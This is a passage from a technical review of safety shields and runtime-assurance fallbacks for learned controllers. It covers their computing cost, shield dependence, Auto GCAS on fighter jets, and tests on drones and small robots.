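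Penalties may not be enough in crowded environments. Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL, an earlier method that trains a policy behind a filter and adds safety terms to the reward. When they removed the filter after training, collisions occurred in 0% to 4% of runs with one robot. With three robots and four obstacles, the rate reached 44% when the robots could sense only their surroundings.

Their own method also trains the policy to imitate the filter. The method generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide and uses the filter to compute a safe action for each. The policy learns from these actions as well as from the safe actions that the robots carried out in training. This fills the gap in the data without endangering any robots, and the algorithm does not have to estimate the value of untried actions.

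With local sensing and no filter, these policies had no collisions in 1,800 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.17%. In the scenes with three robots and four obstacles, 93% to 95% of robots reached their goals. Versions that received information about the whole scene reached their goals more often but collided in 7% to 8% of runs. The method's mathematical limit on the collision probability holds only if the artificial states cover the situations the robots later meet.

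### Keeping the shield on

A policy that depends on its shield does not have to perform worse if the shield always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without any information about its filter can eventually perform as well behind it as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The result covers performance at the end of training but not how long training takes.

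Some recent designs use the shield in training so that the policy adapts to it. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts by training through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that the policy learns task strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. A policy adapted to one filter may need retraining if engineers replace that filter.

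A policy that depends on its shield can perform well while the shield is on. In 2D docking with the simulated Simplex active, silently trained agents docked in 92% of runs and took 483 steps on average, compared with 73% and 605 steps for penalised agents. The Simplex intervened in 28% of the silently trained agents' steps and 18% of the penalised agents' steps. These results give no sign that dependence hurts performance behind the shield, but they do not prove that silent training is better, because the groups also differ by chance.

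Training behind a shield lowers performance mainly when the shield fails. If the shield is unavailable in a fraction q of runs, and the policy's success rate is s₁ with it and s₀ without it, the average success rate falls by q(s₁ − s₀). For the silently trained docking agents, a shield that fails in 1% of runs would lower the success rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

For collisions, even a small q can be too high. If the robots that collided in 98% of unfiltered runs lost their filter in one run in 1,000, they would collide about once per 1,000 runs from this cause alone. With the same rate of filter loss, a policy that collided in 1% of unfiltered runs would collide once per 100,000 runs. If a policy depends on its shield, the shield therefore has to meet almost the entire safety requirement.

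## How much computing time and delay do they add?

Shields and fallbacks need computing time when engineers prepare them and again at every decision, when the decision module checks the proposed action. If a check doesn't finish in time, the system needs a safe way to continue without its result. Designers can shift work between preparation and operation. A shield that took hours to prepare can run in a fraction of a millisecond, but one that needs little preparation usually has to compute more while the machine is moving.

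### Preparing the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues needed at most 2 seconds for each of their small shields. Preparation takes much longer if engineers also analyse the neural network that the shield protects. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this so that the shield can stay off most of the time:

1. A program divides the network's possible inputs into boxes and tests sample points in each. It keeps splitting boxes until it finds no unsafe action in a box or gives up and marks the box as unsafe.
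2. A verification program tries to prove that the network always acts safely in the boxes that passed. A box with a counterexample joins the unsafe ones.
3. Another program merges neighbouring unsafe boxes, because a network can have about 60,000 of them and searching the full list at every step would be slow.
4. During operation, the system calls the shield only if the current input lies in one of the merged boxes.

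Merging can include some safe inputs, so the shield runs slightly more often than necessary, but this doesn't make the system less safe. The table gives the preparation times for five networks that steer a point to a target among obstacles.

| Step | Time per network |
|---|---|
| Dividing and sampling | 4 to 8 minutes |
| Formal verification | 1.4 to 2.3 hours |
| Merging unsafe boxes | 12 to 249 seconds |
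| Generating the shield | 2.7 seconds |

Corsi and colleagues ran these steps on a cluster with 160 processors, so preparation could take longer on an ordinary computer. Formal verification takes most of the time, and its result applies to only one network. After retraining, the shield is still valid, but engineers have to repeat the analysis of where it can stay off. An ordinary shield doesn't need this analysis because it checks every action.

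Preparation can also take human work. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), experts write the safety rule as a formula and prove it with a theorem prover. The four case studies required 32 proofs. The software found 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could complete the others in under an hour. This doesn't include the time to devise the formulas, which depends on how well the experts understand the machine.

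### Checking each decision

A proven formula is very cheap to check. One of Feng and colleagues' examples is a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. At position x and speed v, it may accelerate for the next time step T only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where A is its acceleration and B its braking deceleration. The left-hand side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for one step and then braked. With a speed of 30 m/s, a time step of 1 s, and A and B both 4 m/s², the train needs 176.5 m of free track. The decision module can calculate this with a few multiplications.

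The formula assumes a level track. If the slope is unknown and could add as much as 3 m/s² of acceleration in the direction of travel, a shield that always assumes the worst case requires 718 m. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield measures the slope during operation and uses statistics to narrow its possible range, which lets the train accelerate closer to the stopping point. The estimates could be wrong, so the designer sets a limit on the probability of a safety violation, such as one in ten million per run.

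The following table compares the added computing time with the effect on the return. The fixed shield doesn't use the measurements to relax its rule.

| Task | Time added per step by adaptive shield | Share of training time | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 2.44 ms | 14.3% | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Train on varying tracks | 0.38 ms | 2.5% | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 to 10.0 |
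| Robot searching for a bridge | 0.53 ms | 3.8% | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 1.02 ms | 7.2% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The shielded controllers never crashed, while the unshielded ones crashed an average of 94 to 987 times during training. Most of the added time went into the estimates. The safety check and fallback together took only 0.05 to 0.23 ms per step in unoptimised Python.

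The percentages are low partly because the rest of each training step is slow. They imply that a step took 14 to 17 ms in total. Adding the same 2.44 ms to a controller that needs 1 ms per decision would more than triple its computing time, but even then the delay would hardly matter for a train that makes one decision per second.

Corsi and colleagues measured the overhead relative to running the neural network alone, which gives much larger numbers. Their second task was robot navigation without a map.

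| Task | Computing time with full shield | Steps with partial shield active | Computing time with partial shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point among obstacles, five networks | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Robot navigation, two networks | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 53% to 62% | 3.5 to 3.6 times |
| Robot navigation, other three networks | 4.5 to 4.6 times | 1% to 3% | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

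In the first task, the full shield overrode only 5% to 11% of actions, so it spent most of its computing time confirming actions that were already safe. Running it only in the unsafe boxes cut total computing time by 41% to 65%. The absolute overhead depends on the network's speed and on the safety rules, for which Corsi and colleagues used 1,000 logical formulas per task. If the network needs 0.1 ms, a factor of 40 means 4 ms, which is short enough for many robots.

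The savings have a limit because the system still has to find out whether the current input lies in an unsafe box. If the full shield multiplies the computing time by F and the partial shield is active in a share a of steps, the expected factor is

1 + a(F − 1)

For the three networks in the last row, this gives 1.05 to 1.12, but the measured values are 1.5 to 1.8. Searching the list of boxes probably accounts for much of the difference, although the runs may also have differed in length. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification in the navigation task to save time, so the partial shield there has only a statistical guarantee.

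A shield that limits the risk of a whole run has to account for past steps, so its checks get slower as the run goes on. For the optimistic and pessimistic shields of Heck and colleagues, the time per decision grows at most in proportion to the numbers of past steps, actions and states. For the shields they build from records, this limit depends on the number of stored permissions instead of the number of states.

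Adding a permission to such a shield takes longer, because the system has to recalculate the worst risk that any controller could now cause. The time for one recalculation grows with the number of stored permissions, so if the system starts from scratch each time, the total building time grows with the square of that number. In most cases, these shields were nearly as permissive after 40,000 recorded steps as after a million. If the number of permissions were proportional to the number of steps, stopping at 40,000 would cut the maximum time per decision by a factor of 25 and the building time by a factor of 625.

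### Why some checks take much longer

The number of state variables matters most for shields that store an answer for every state. If each variable can take ten values, a robot with two position and two velocity variables has 10,000 states. Seven such robots have 28 variables and 10²⁸ joint states, far too many to store. Feng and colleagues note that automated methods of this kind scale poorly with the number of dimensions and lose precision when they divide continuous motion into separate states.

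Simulation during operation avoids the table because the system only has to simulate forward from its current state. This takes little computation if the model predicts a single future. In a random environment, the number of possible futures can grow exponentially with the planning horizon, the number of steps the shield looks ahead. With two possible outcomes per step, there are 32,768 paths over 15 steps, the horizon of Könighofer and colleagues' Snake shield, and more than a million over 20. A program can merge paths that lead to the same state, but this helps less when few paths do.

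For continuous motion, the check has to follow a set of possible states if the sensors or the model are uncertain. Mehmood and colleagues measured how long this takes for Black-Box Simplex, which checks a complete escape plan at every step. They used seven simulated robots with 28 state variables and described the set of possible states by a centre and a list of vectors. Each vector gives how far the true state may lie from the centre in one direction. At every simulated step, the program multiplies all the vectors by a matrix that describes the robots' motion.

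| Source of uncertainty | Vectors after 12 steps | Time per check on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor errors in the starting state | 112 | 1.5 ms |
| Small disturbances at every step | 364 | 2 ms |

The robots receive a command every 0.3 s, so either check uses less than 1% of the available time. The measurements include the time needed to calculate the possible states but not the time the two controllers need to plan.

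Sensor errors leave the number of vectors constant, while disturbances add 28 vectors per step, one for each state variable. For n variables, multiplying one vector by the matrix takes up to n² multiplications. Over h steps with disturbances, the total is about n³h²/2. Doubling both the number of robots and the horizon could therefore make the calculation take 32 times as long, or about 64 ms. That would still fit into the robots' time step, but not into a 20 ms step. A program can reduce the work by doing a separate calculation for each robot that moves independently.

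This method is fast because the robots' motion follows linear equations. In their simulations of F-16 fighters, which have nonlinear equations, Mehmood and colleagues calculated a single future with no uncertainty. They consider set calculations currently intractable for large nonlinear systems, and 15 aircraft together have 240 state variables. The aircraft timings below therefore leave out computing time that a real system would need.

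### When time runs out

The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. The system chooses a new command every 2 seconds, in which one processor can simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft. For 15 aircraft, this leaves about 7 seconds each:

2 × 55 / 15 ≈ 7.3 seconds

The fallback also simulates the aircraft to make its plan. If it shared the processor with the decision module, the check would have only about half of this time. Each aircraft must run the avoidance networks against every other aircraft, a total of 210 pairs at each simulated step.

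Seven seconds is unlikely to be enough for many manoeuvres. Even the avoidance system's strong turn is meant to change direction by only 3 degrees per second, so a quarter turn takes 30 seconds. Simulating 30 seconds for 15 aircraft would take one processor about 8 seconds. Five processors could do it in 2 seconds if they shared the work evenly, and faster code could reduce the number of processors needed. Without enough computing power, the decision module would often have to stop before checking the whole plan.

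This doesn't make Black-Box Simplex unsafe, because the system then continues with the stored safe plan. In the robot tests, a plan consists of the untrusted controller's command, ten fallback commands and a final command to keep moving at constant speed. Each command lasts 0.3 seconds, so the plan covers 3.6 seconds, after which the robots repeat the last command.

A slow check instead reduces performance. If one check in ten runs out of time, the untrusted controller loses control in at least 10% of steps, even if all its commands are safe. If no check ever finishes, the system never leaves its starting plan, in which the aircraft fly in circles. Mehmood and colleagues therefore say their design turns a safety problem into the problem of making checks fast enough. The proof still requires that the system can stop a check at the deadline and send the stored command on time. They suggest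 putting the controllers on separate hardware so that a crash in one cannot stop the whole system.

An ordinary Simplex system can handle a late check in a similar way. The previous check ensured that the machine would still be in the recoverable region after the last action, so the fallback can take over from there, provided it computes its command quickly. A safety filter that has to finish an optimisation before it can send any command needs a separate backup for when the optimisation runs late.

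Another solution is a check that can stop at any time and still give a safe answer. Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha presented such a method, called real-time reachability, at a conference in 2014, and *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) developed it further. The decision module first roughly calculates all the states the machine could reach. The result may include impossible states, but it never leaves out a possible one. If the result includes any unsafe states, the module repeats the calculation more precisely until it can rule out danger or runs out of time.

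Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has an obstacle 30 m ahead. It needs 5 seconds and 25 m to stop. A simple way to estimate the stopping distance is to divide the 5 seconds into n equal intervals and assume that the car travels through each interval at the speed it had at the start of that interval. This gives 25 + 25/n metres.

| Intervals | Estimated stopping distance | Result |
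|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m | Cannot rule out a crash |
| 2 | 37.5 m | Cannot rule out a crash |
| 4 | 31.3 m | Cannot rule out a crash |
| 8 | 28.1 m | Safe |

If time runs out after the third calculation, the fallback takes over even though the car could still have stopped. The error is always on the safe side, so a faster processor lets the learned controller stay in control more often but doesn't make the car safer.

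Combining this method with a precomputed safe set more than doubled the region that the system could verify as recoverable for an inverted pendulum with limited motor power, compared with an earlier approach. The method also ran on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, so it doesn't require a powerful computer, at least for small systems.

### Repairing the controller once

If a machine repeatedly encounters the same obstacle, changing the controller can take less computing time than correcting it every time. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies machines that have a proof of safety for their original environment and then encounter new, permanent obstacles. The proof is a barrier certificate like the one in the microgrid, except that a neural network computes it.

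The method draws a box around the new obstacle and leaves the controller and the certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the last layer of the certificate network, a linear optimisation problem that takes about 8 to 15 seconds to solve. If this fails, it also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both for the box. Once it has verified that the old and new certificates fit together where the machine crosses the border of the box, the machine needs no shield for this obstacle.

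Lv and colleagues compared the repair with a shield over 200 runs. The repair times are cumulative, and the last column shows the number of runs after which repairing takes less total time than shielding, assuming the shield takes the same time in every run.

| Task and number of new obstacles | Repair time | Shield time | Shield interventions | Average reward, repair | Average reward, shield | Repair cheaper from run |
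|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, one | 67.9 s | 269.8 s | 622 | 57.10 | 56.14 | 51 |
| B1, two | 81.4 s | 413.6 s | 972 | 55.37 | 53.96 | 40 |
| B1, three | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | 1,354 | 54.59 | 51.30 | 34 |
| B2, one | 50.1 s | 102.0 s | 241 | 95.11 | 94.83 | 99 |
| B2, two | 104.5 s | 116.2 s | 270 | 94.89 | 94.12 | 180 |
| B2, three | 115.4 s | 158.6 s | 389 | 94.70 | 93.05 | 146 |

The shield's computing time was almost proportional to the number of interventions, at 0.41 to 0.43 seconds each. This is much slower than the checks described above, so a faster shield would move the break-even point to a later run. The repaired controllers received slightly more reward and succeeded in all runs, while the shielded ones succeeded in 97% of runs in B1 with three obstacles and 99% in B2.

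The comparison doesn't include the time the machine might spend waiting for a repair. In two other tasks, the first obstacle required local retraining, and the repairs took 322 and 932 seconds. Repairs for later obstacles took between 29 and 86 seconds because the method could reuse the repaired certificate. Until a repair is complete, the machine has no valid proof for the new obstacle and has to stop, avoid the area or use a shield. Lv and colleagues consider shields better for obstacles that soon disappear. For a permanent obstacle, engineers could use a shield at first and switch it off once the repair is finished.

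## What has been measured on real aircraft and robots?

Most of the figures so far come from simulations. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls a fighter jet up just before it would hit the ground, has the longest record on real machines. The US Air Force has used it on the F-16 since 2014 and on the F-35 since 2019. Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, so its evidence about fallbacks is direct but its evidence about learned controllers is only indirect. Measurements of protected learned controllers on real hardware are much scarcer and come mainly from small robots.

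### How Auto GCAS chooses the moment to act

A pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground after passing out in a hard turn, losing track of which way is up, or concentrating too long on a target. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such accidents in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

Auto GCAS resembles a Simplex system with the pilot as the untrusted controller. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile generated from onboard elevation data. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can cancel the recovery at any time, whereas a Simplex system never lets the untrusted controller overrule the fallback.

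To act at the last moment, the system has to allow for the height that the aircraft loses during the recovery itself. Suppose a jet is diving at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 250 m/s, so that it descends 125 m every second. If the roll takes 2 seconds, the jet loses 250 m before it starts to pull up. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, which leaves 4 g to bend the path upwards, and the jet loses a further

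250² × (1 − cos 30°) / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 213 m

before it flies level. The recovery must therefore start at least 463 m above flat ground. A system that acted one second earlier would take over at 588 m and deny the pilot 125 m of height that the jet could still use safely.

Acting too early would be a serious problem for a fighter, because pilots fly low and dive towards ground targets on purpose. After the 2010 flight tests, engineers adjusted the path prediction, the recovery manoeuvre, the height buffers and the pilot's controls. Fabara says these changes were meant to protect in more situations and cause fewer nuisance activations. A larger height buffer helps only with protection, because it makes the system act sooner in every dive, but a more accurate prediction can help with both by allowing a smaller buffer with the same protection.

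A warning can also reduce unnecessary takeovers. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system on the F-35A first prompts the pilot to act, takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns control once the aircraft is out of danger.

### Saves and unwanted activations

In flight tests that ended in autumn 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. Fabara puts the total for the 2010 project at more than 2,000, and neither Fabara nor the command explains the difference. Zero failures in 1,670 recoveries is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2% per recovery. The tests averaged 16 recoveries per flight, so the pilots must have triggered them deliberately, and the average doesn't show how often the system acts in ordinary flying.

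The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest official count. The head of the Israeli branch of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claimed at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. In 2012, the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet.

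The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that Auto GCAS had saved 10 aircraft in just under six years, as of July 2020. With about 600 equipped F-16s, that is roughly one save per 350 aircraft-years, or 1.7 saves a year across the fleet. The accidents Fabara counted average 2.6 a year. The two rates are close enough that most of the saves plausibly prevented real crashes, although the fleet and its missions changed between the two periods.

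The number of saves counts only some of Auto GCAS's interventions, because it leaves out recoveries that the pilot could have flown without help and recoveries that interrupted safe flight. These public accounts give no rate of unwanted activations, per flight or per flight hour, so readers can't tell how much the system disturbs normal flying. The accounts do show that its developers considered the disturbance important enough to redesign parts of the system.

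The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the ground collisions it targets. These collisions cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so the system could in theory prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. Their share of aircraft losses is less clear. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, gives 26%, while the laboratory has put it at about half of all F-16 losses.

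Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem than many fallbacks for learned controllers, because the terrain doesn't move and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere. Pilots try to avoid the ground themselves and need help only when something has gone badly wrong. A learned controller may instead operate close to the safety limit all the time because its reward encourages this, as Brorholt and colleagues' simulated cruise controller did. The low rate of saves on the F-16 is therefore a poor guide to how often such a controller would need its fallback.

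### Limits and retrofitting

Auto GCAS depends on GPS and its terrain database, and it does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. In 2017 the laboratory successfully flight-tested an extended system for both ground and mid-air collisions, but fielding it requires a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to exchange positions. Without that link, the decision module lacks the position data it needs, even if the recovery manoeuvre is good.

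Auto GCAS also cannot act if the mission computer fails, because it relies on that computer's data, according to a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. He was speaking after an F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea, and cautioned against assuming that the system would have prevented the accident.

The engineering work that Auto GCAS requires depends heavily on the aircraft. F-16s with digital flight controls need only a software update. Research that helped to win approval for the system concluded that every dollar spent would preserve $65 worth of aircraft, according to Air Combat Command. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, a partly digital flight computer and adapted software. Taiwan opened talks about the installation in 2018 and, as of January 2026, hoped to complete it by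 the end of 2027. Its pilots fly without the system in the meantime, and in December 2025 one of them passed out during a hard manoeuvre. His jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before another pilot's calls woke him.

*Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the US Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version of this established fallback in April 2026.

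### Learned controllers in aviation

Learned controllers have flown a full-size fighter, but the public evidence on how often they needed protection is weak. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* reports more than 60 test flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16, between December 2022 and early 2026. In some, a learned controller flew mock combat against a human pilot from as close as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could switch it off but reportedly never had to.

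Zero disengagements in 60 flights is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% per flight. The figure comes from a company blog, not a test report, and covers only the manual switch, so it would not include any corrections that automatic limits made to the learned controller's commands. The result is encouraging for the learned controller but doesn't measure how much runtime assurance reduced performance.

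Other aerospace results in this field come from simulations or proofs. For example, Hamilton and colleagues simulated docking spacecraft, and Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center used a theorem prover to verify three Simplex designs for drones. They neither flew nor simulated the designs, but their proofs show how the time between safety checks affects the room left for the learned controller.

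In one design, two drones fly towards each other, and the fallback moves one of them sideways until they can pass safely. The fallback has to take over when the distance between them falls to

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the required separation, V the maximum speed of each drone, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between two checks. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by D, and 2V is the fastest speed at which the drones can approach each other. With D = 20 m, V = 15 m/s and A = 2 m/s², the takeover distance is 157 m if the system checks every 0.1 s and 184 m if it checks once a second. Slower checking therefore takes control away from the learned controller earlier, even when every check works perfectly.

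Another design keeps a fixed-wing drone inside a circular airspace. The learned controller is allowed to fly the drone within an inner circle. If the drone leaves that circle, the fallback turns it towards the centre and flies it back. The ring around the inner circle must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the largest turning radius. The inner circle also has a minimum radius, because otherwise the centre could lie inside the drone's turning circle and the drone could never turn to face it.

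If the drone can fly at up to 20 m/s along each horizontal axis and turns at 0.2 radians per second, and the system checks its position every 0.1 s, the ring must be 286 m wide and the inner circle at least 400 m in radius. The learned controller can then use only 34% of the area in the smallest possible airspace and 73% in an airspace with a radius of 2 km. The interval between checks accounts for only 3 m of the ring's width and the turn accounts for the rest, so tighter turns would free far more room than a faster computer.

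Aviation bodies have begun to write guidance for such systems. Slagel and colleagues cite F3269-21, a 2021 standard practice from the standards organisation ASTM International for using runtime assurance to keep aircraft systems with complex functions within safe bounds. NASA followed in 2023 with preliminary recommendations on runtime assurance in aeronautical products. Slagel and colleagues present their proofs as a way to verify a design before it flies, and they do not address the many difficulties of putting runtime assurance into an industrial product.

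### The SOTER drone

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is one of the few papers that directly compare a fast controller, its fallback and the combination of both. It presents a programming framework for robots in which each untrusted component gets its own fallback and decision module. Desai and colleagues used the framework for a surveillance drone that had to visit a series of points in a city without hitting buildings or running out of battery. They assumed that all obstacles were fixed and known in advance and that there was no wind.

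The decision module checks whether any possible command could take the drone out of the safe region within two check intervals. It uses two because it could detect the danger late in the first interval, and the fallback needs time to start. In the example program, the module runs every 150 milliseconds, so it checks 300 milliseconds ahead. The fallback returns control once the drone is in a smaller region from which no command could cause a collision within that time.

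The fast controller for this test was the conventional software of an open-source autopilot, which sometimes overshot a turn and hit an obstacle. The average times for a short course with four points were as follows:

| Controller | Average time |
|---|---|
| Fast controller alone, with a risk of collision | 10 s |
| Fast controller with fallback | 14 s |
| Fallback alone | 24 s |

The drone finished its trip 14 seconds sooner with the fast controller alone than with the fallback alone. With SOTER's protection, it finished 10 seconds sooner than with the fallback, and the trip took 40% longer than with the fast controller alone. Desai and colleagues tested SOTER in simulation and on real drones, but they don't specify which produced these times.

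If each controller flew at its usual pace and takeovers caused no other delay, we can estimate from these times that the fallback flew the drone for about 7 of the 14 seconds. The true share could be lower because the fallback also pushes the drone back from obstacles, which takes extra time.

In a much longer test, a simulated drone flew about 1,505 km between random points in 104 hours. The fallbacks prevented a potential failure 109 times, or about once per flight hour. The untrusted components were in control more than 96% of the time, so even if the drone had made no progress under the fallbacks, it would have lost less than 4% of its time. On the short course, it lost 29% of its speed. The difference suggests that the slowdown depends strongly on how many tight turns and obstacles a mission contains.

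The 109 takeovers include responses to several kinds of danger. One fallback steers the drone away from obstacles, and another lands it when the battery runs low. The battery module returns control only once the charge exceeds 85%, so a battery takeover can last much longer than a correction near a wall. A third module checks the planned routes. Desai and colleagues deliberately put errors into the route planner to test that module, so a system with a correct planner might need fewer takeovers.

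In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) tested a later version of the framework on a simulated drone whose route planner had no information about where the walls were. The decision module checked the next one or two points on the route and sent the drone back to the middle of the area if any of them was too close to a wall. Checking two points instead of one kept the drone further from the walls, which made it safer but reduced the space it could use.

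Shivakumar and colleagues also simulated two delivery robots whose fallbacks can reduce the work they do. If both robots are heading for the same place, one waits for the other. If a destination lies outside the permitted area, the robot skips it and goes to the next. Skipping a delivery saves time, so measuring only travel time would make this fallback look better than it is. When several monitors detect danger at once, the robots follow a priority order that the programmers had to set by hand: collision avoidance first, then the area limit, then the battery.

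### A delivery robot on a pavement

A fallback that keeps control for too long can remove almost all the advantage of a learned controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, studied a delivery robot with a top speed of 1 m/s that has to stay within 1 m of a planned path, because the pavement is about 2 m wide. They trained one neural network fully and stopped training another early so that it would make dangerous mistakes. The fallback is a simple path follower that steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

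The table shows their simulation results from 30 runs per controller on each of two tracks, a gently curving one and a 70 m one with sharp corners.

| Controller | Speed, curved | Largest deviation, curved | Speed, corners | Largest deviation, corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.498 m/s | 0.202 m | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Fully trained network alone | 0.544 m/s | 0.227 m | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
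| Fully trained network with fallback | 0.543 m/s | 0.192 m | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Under-trained network alone | 0.784 m/s | 2.875 m | 0.805 m/s | 2.753 m |
| Under-trained network with fallback | 0.589 m/s | 0.589 m | 0.500 m/s | 0.936 m |

On the curved track, the fully trained network hardly needed the fallback and lost almost no speed. On the track with corners, the robot was 33% slower with the fallback than without it. The fallback kept it within the 1 m limit, which the network alone exceeded, but the combination was barely faster than the fallback alone.

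The rule for handing control back to the network explains much of this loss. Jäger and colleagues simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. From the states in which they allow a takeover, the fallback needed up to 12.45 seconds to bring the robot back to the path, so they let it keep control for that long after every takeover. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in this time. The straight sections between corners are only 7.5 or 10 m long, so if a corner triggers a takeover, the network has just a few metres to drive faster before the next corner.

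Most takeovers probably didn't need the full 12.45 seconds. SOTER returns control to the drone's main controller as soon as the drone reaches a sufficiently safe position, and doing the same here could save time. Jäger and colleagues suggest that the robot could switch sooner in some cases as long as the average time between switches stays high enough, but this requires closer monitoring.

A better fallback might help even more. In the same simulations, a more advanced conventional path follower averaged 0.949 m/s on the track with corners, almost twice as fast as the protected learned controller. It stayed within 0.734 m of the path, which also met the safety limit. Jäger and colleagues consider it provably stable too, but they built their fallback from the simpler, slower method. Their results give little reason to use the learned controller for this task, although it might do better in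 conditions that conventional methods cannot handle.

They also ran the under-trained network with its fallback on a real robot but published a video of the test and no measurements, so the reported loss of speed comes from simulation.

### Costs that appear only on hardware

Many simulations pause while the controller computes its next command. A real machine keeps moving, so a correct command can come too late. SOTER's long test included this effect because it ran the drone's actual flight software on an ordinary operating system. The simulated drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every case, the decision module had switched to the fallback, but the operating system didn't run it in time.

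The safety proof assumes that the fallback starts on schedule, so these crashes don't contradict it. The fallback came too late in 24% of all takeovers if the 109 prevented failures exclude the crashes, or 31% if they include them. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, could have avoided the crashes, but they hadn't yet tested one.

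The design of Nesti and colleagues uses real hardware to deal with this problem. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, keeps the neural network apart from the fallback and the monitor. On their pendulum, the system has to send a command every 4 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues measured the time that each part took in 10,000 samples:

| Part of the control loop | Shortest time | Longest time |
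|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Reading the network's command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Computing the instability index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Choosing the controller | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Sending the state to the network | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Complete round trip, including the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

Computing the instability index and choosing the controller together never took more than 4 µs, or 0.1% of the available time. The round trip through the network took far longer, varied by a factor of 14, and in the slowest case finished only 24 µs before the deadline. The virtual machines probably cause little of this delay, because messages on the group's similarly built rover took 10 µs or less to travel there and back in over 99% of cases. Most of the variation presumably comes from the network's software and the ordinary Linux system it runs on.

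All 10,000 round trips met the deadline, but at 250 commands per second they cover only 40 seconds of operation. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 late commands per 10,000, or one every 13 seconds, and each late command could trigger a takeover.

The limited hardware also affected the safety check. Strictly, the monitor should predict the state after the network's next command, as the decision module on Phan and colleagues' rover does. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time, which they judged acceptable because their safe region is much smaller than the true one and the omission caused no problems in their experiments. Jäger and colleagues also left it out, but because their robot can move up to 5 cm between two commands, they reduced the permitted deviation from 68.1 to 63.1 cm. This takes no computing time but gives the learned controller slightly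 less room.

Separating the two controllers also leaves fewer processor cores for the network. On the pendulum, the fallback and monitor use one core and 256 MB of memory, while the network has three cores and 2 GB. On the rover, the safe side needs two cores because it runs more complicated software. Every sensor and connection must also be assigned to one side. The laser scanner and motors are on the safe side, and the camera and internet connection are on the network's side. Nesti and colleagues needed several attempts to find a workable division, and they have not yet measured how much extra power the design uses.

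Nesti and colleagues' rover drives along a corridor about 2 m wide. As it gets closer to an obstacle, its fallback limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover. They set these limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the smooth floor. In front, they left enough room to stop from the top speed of about 3 m/s. At the sides, they chose smaller distances, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the narrow corridor. They accepted the smaller side distances because the network normally drives no faster than 1 m/s.

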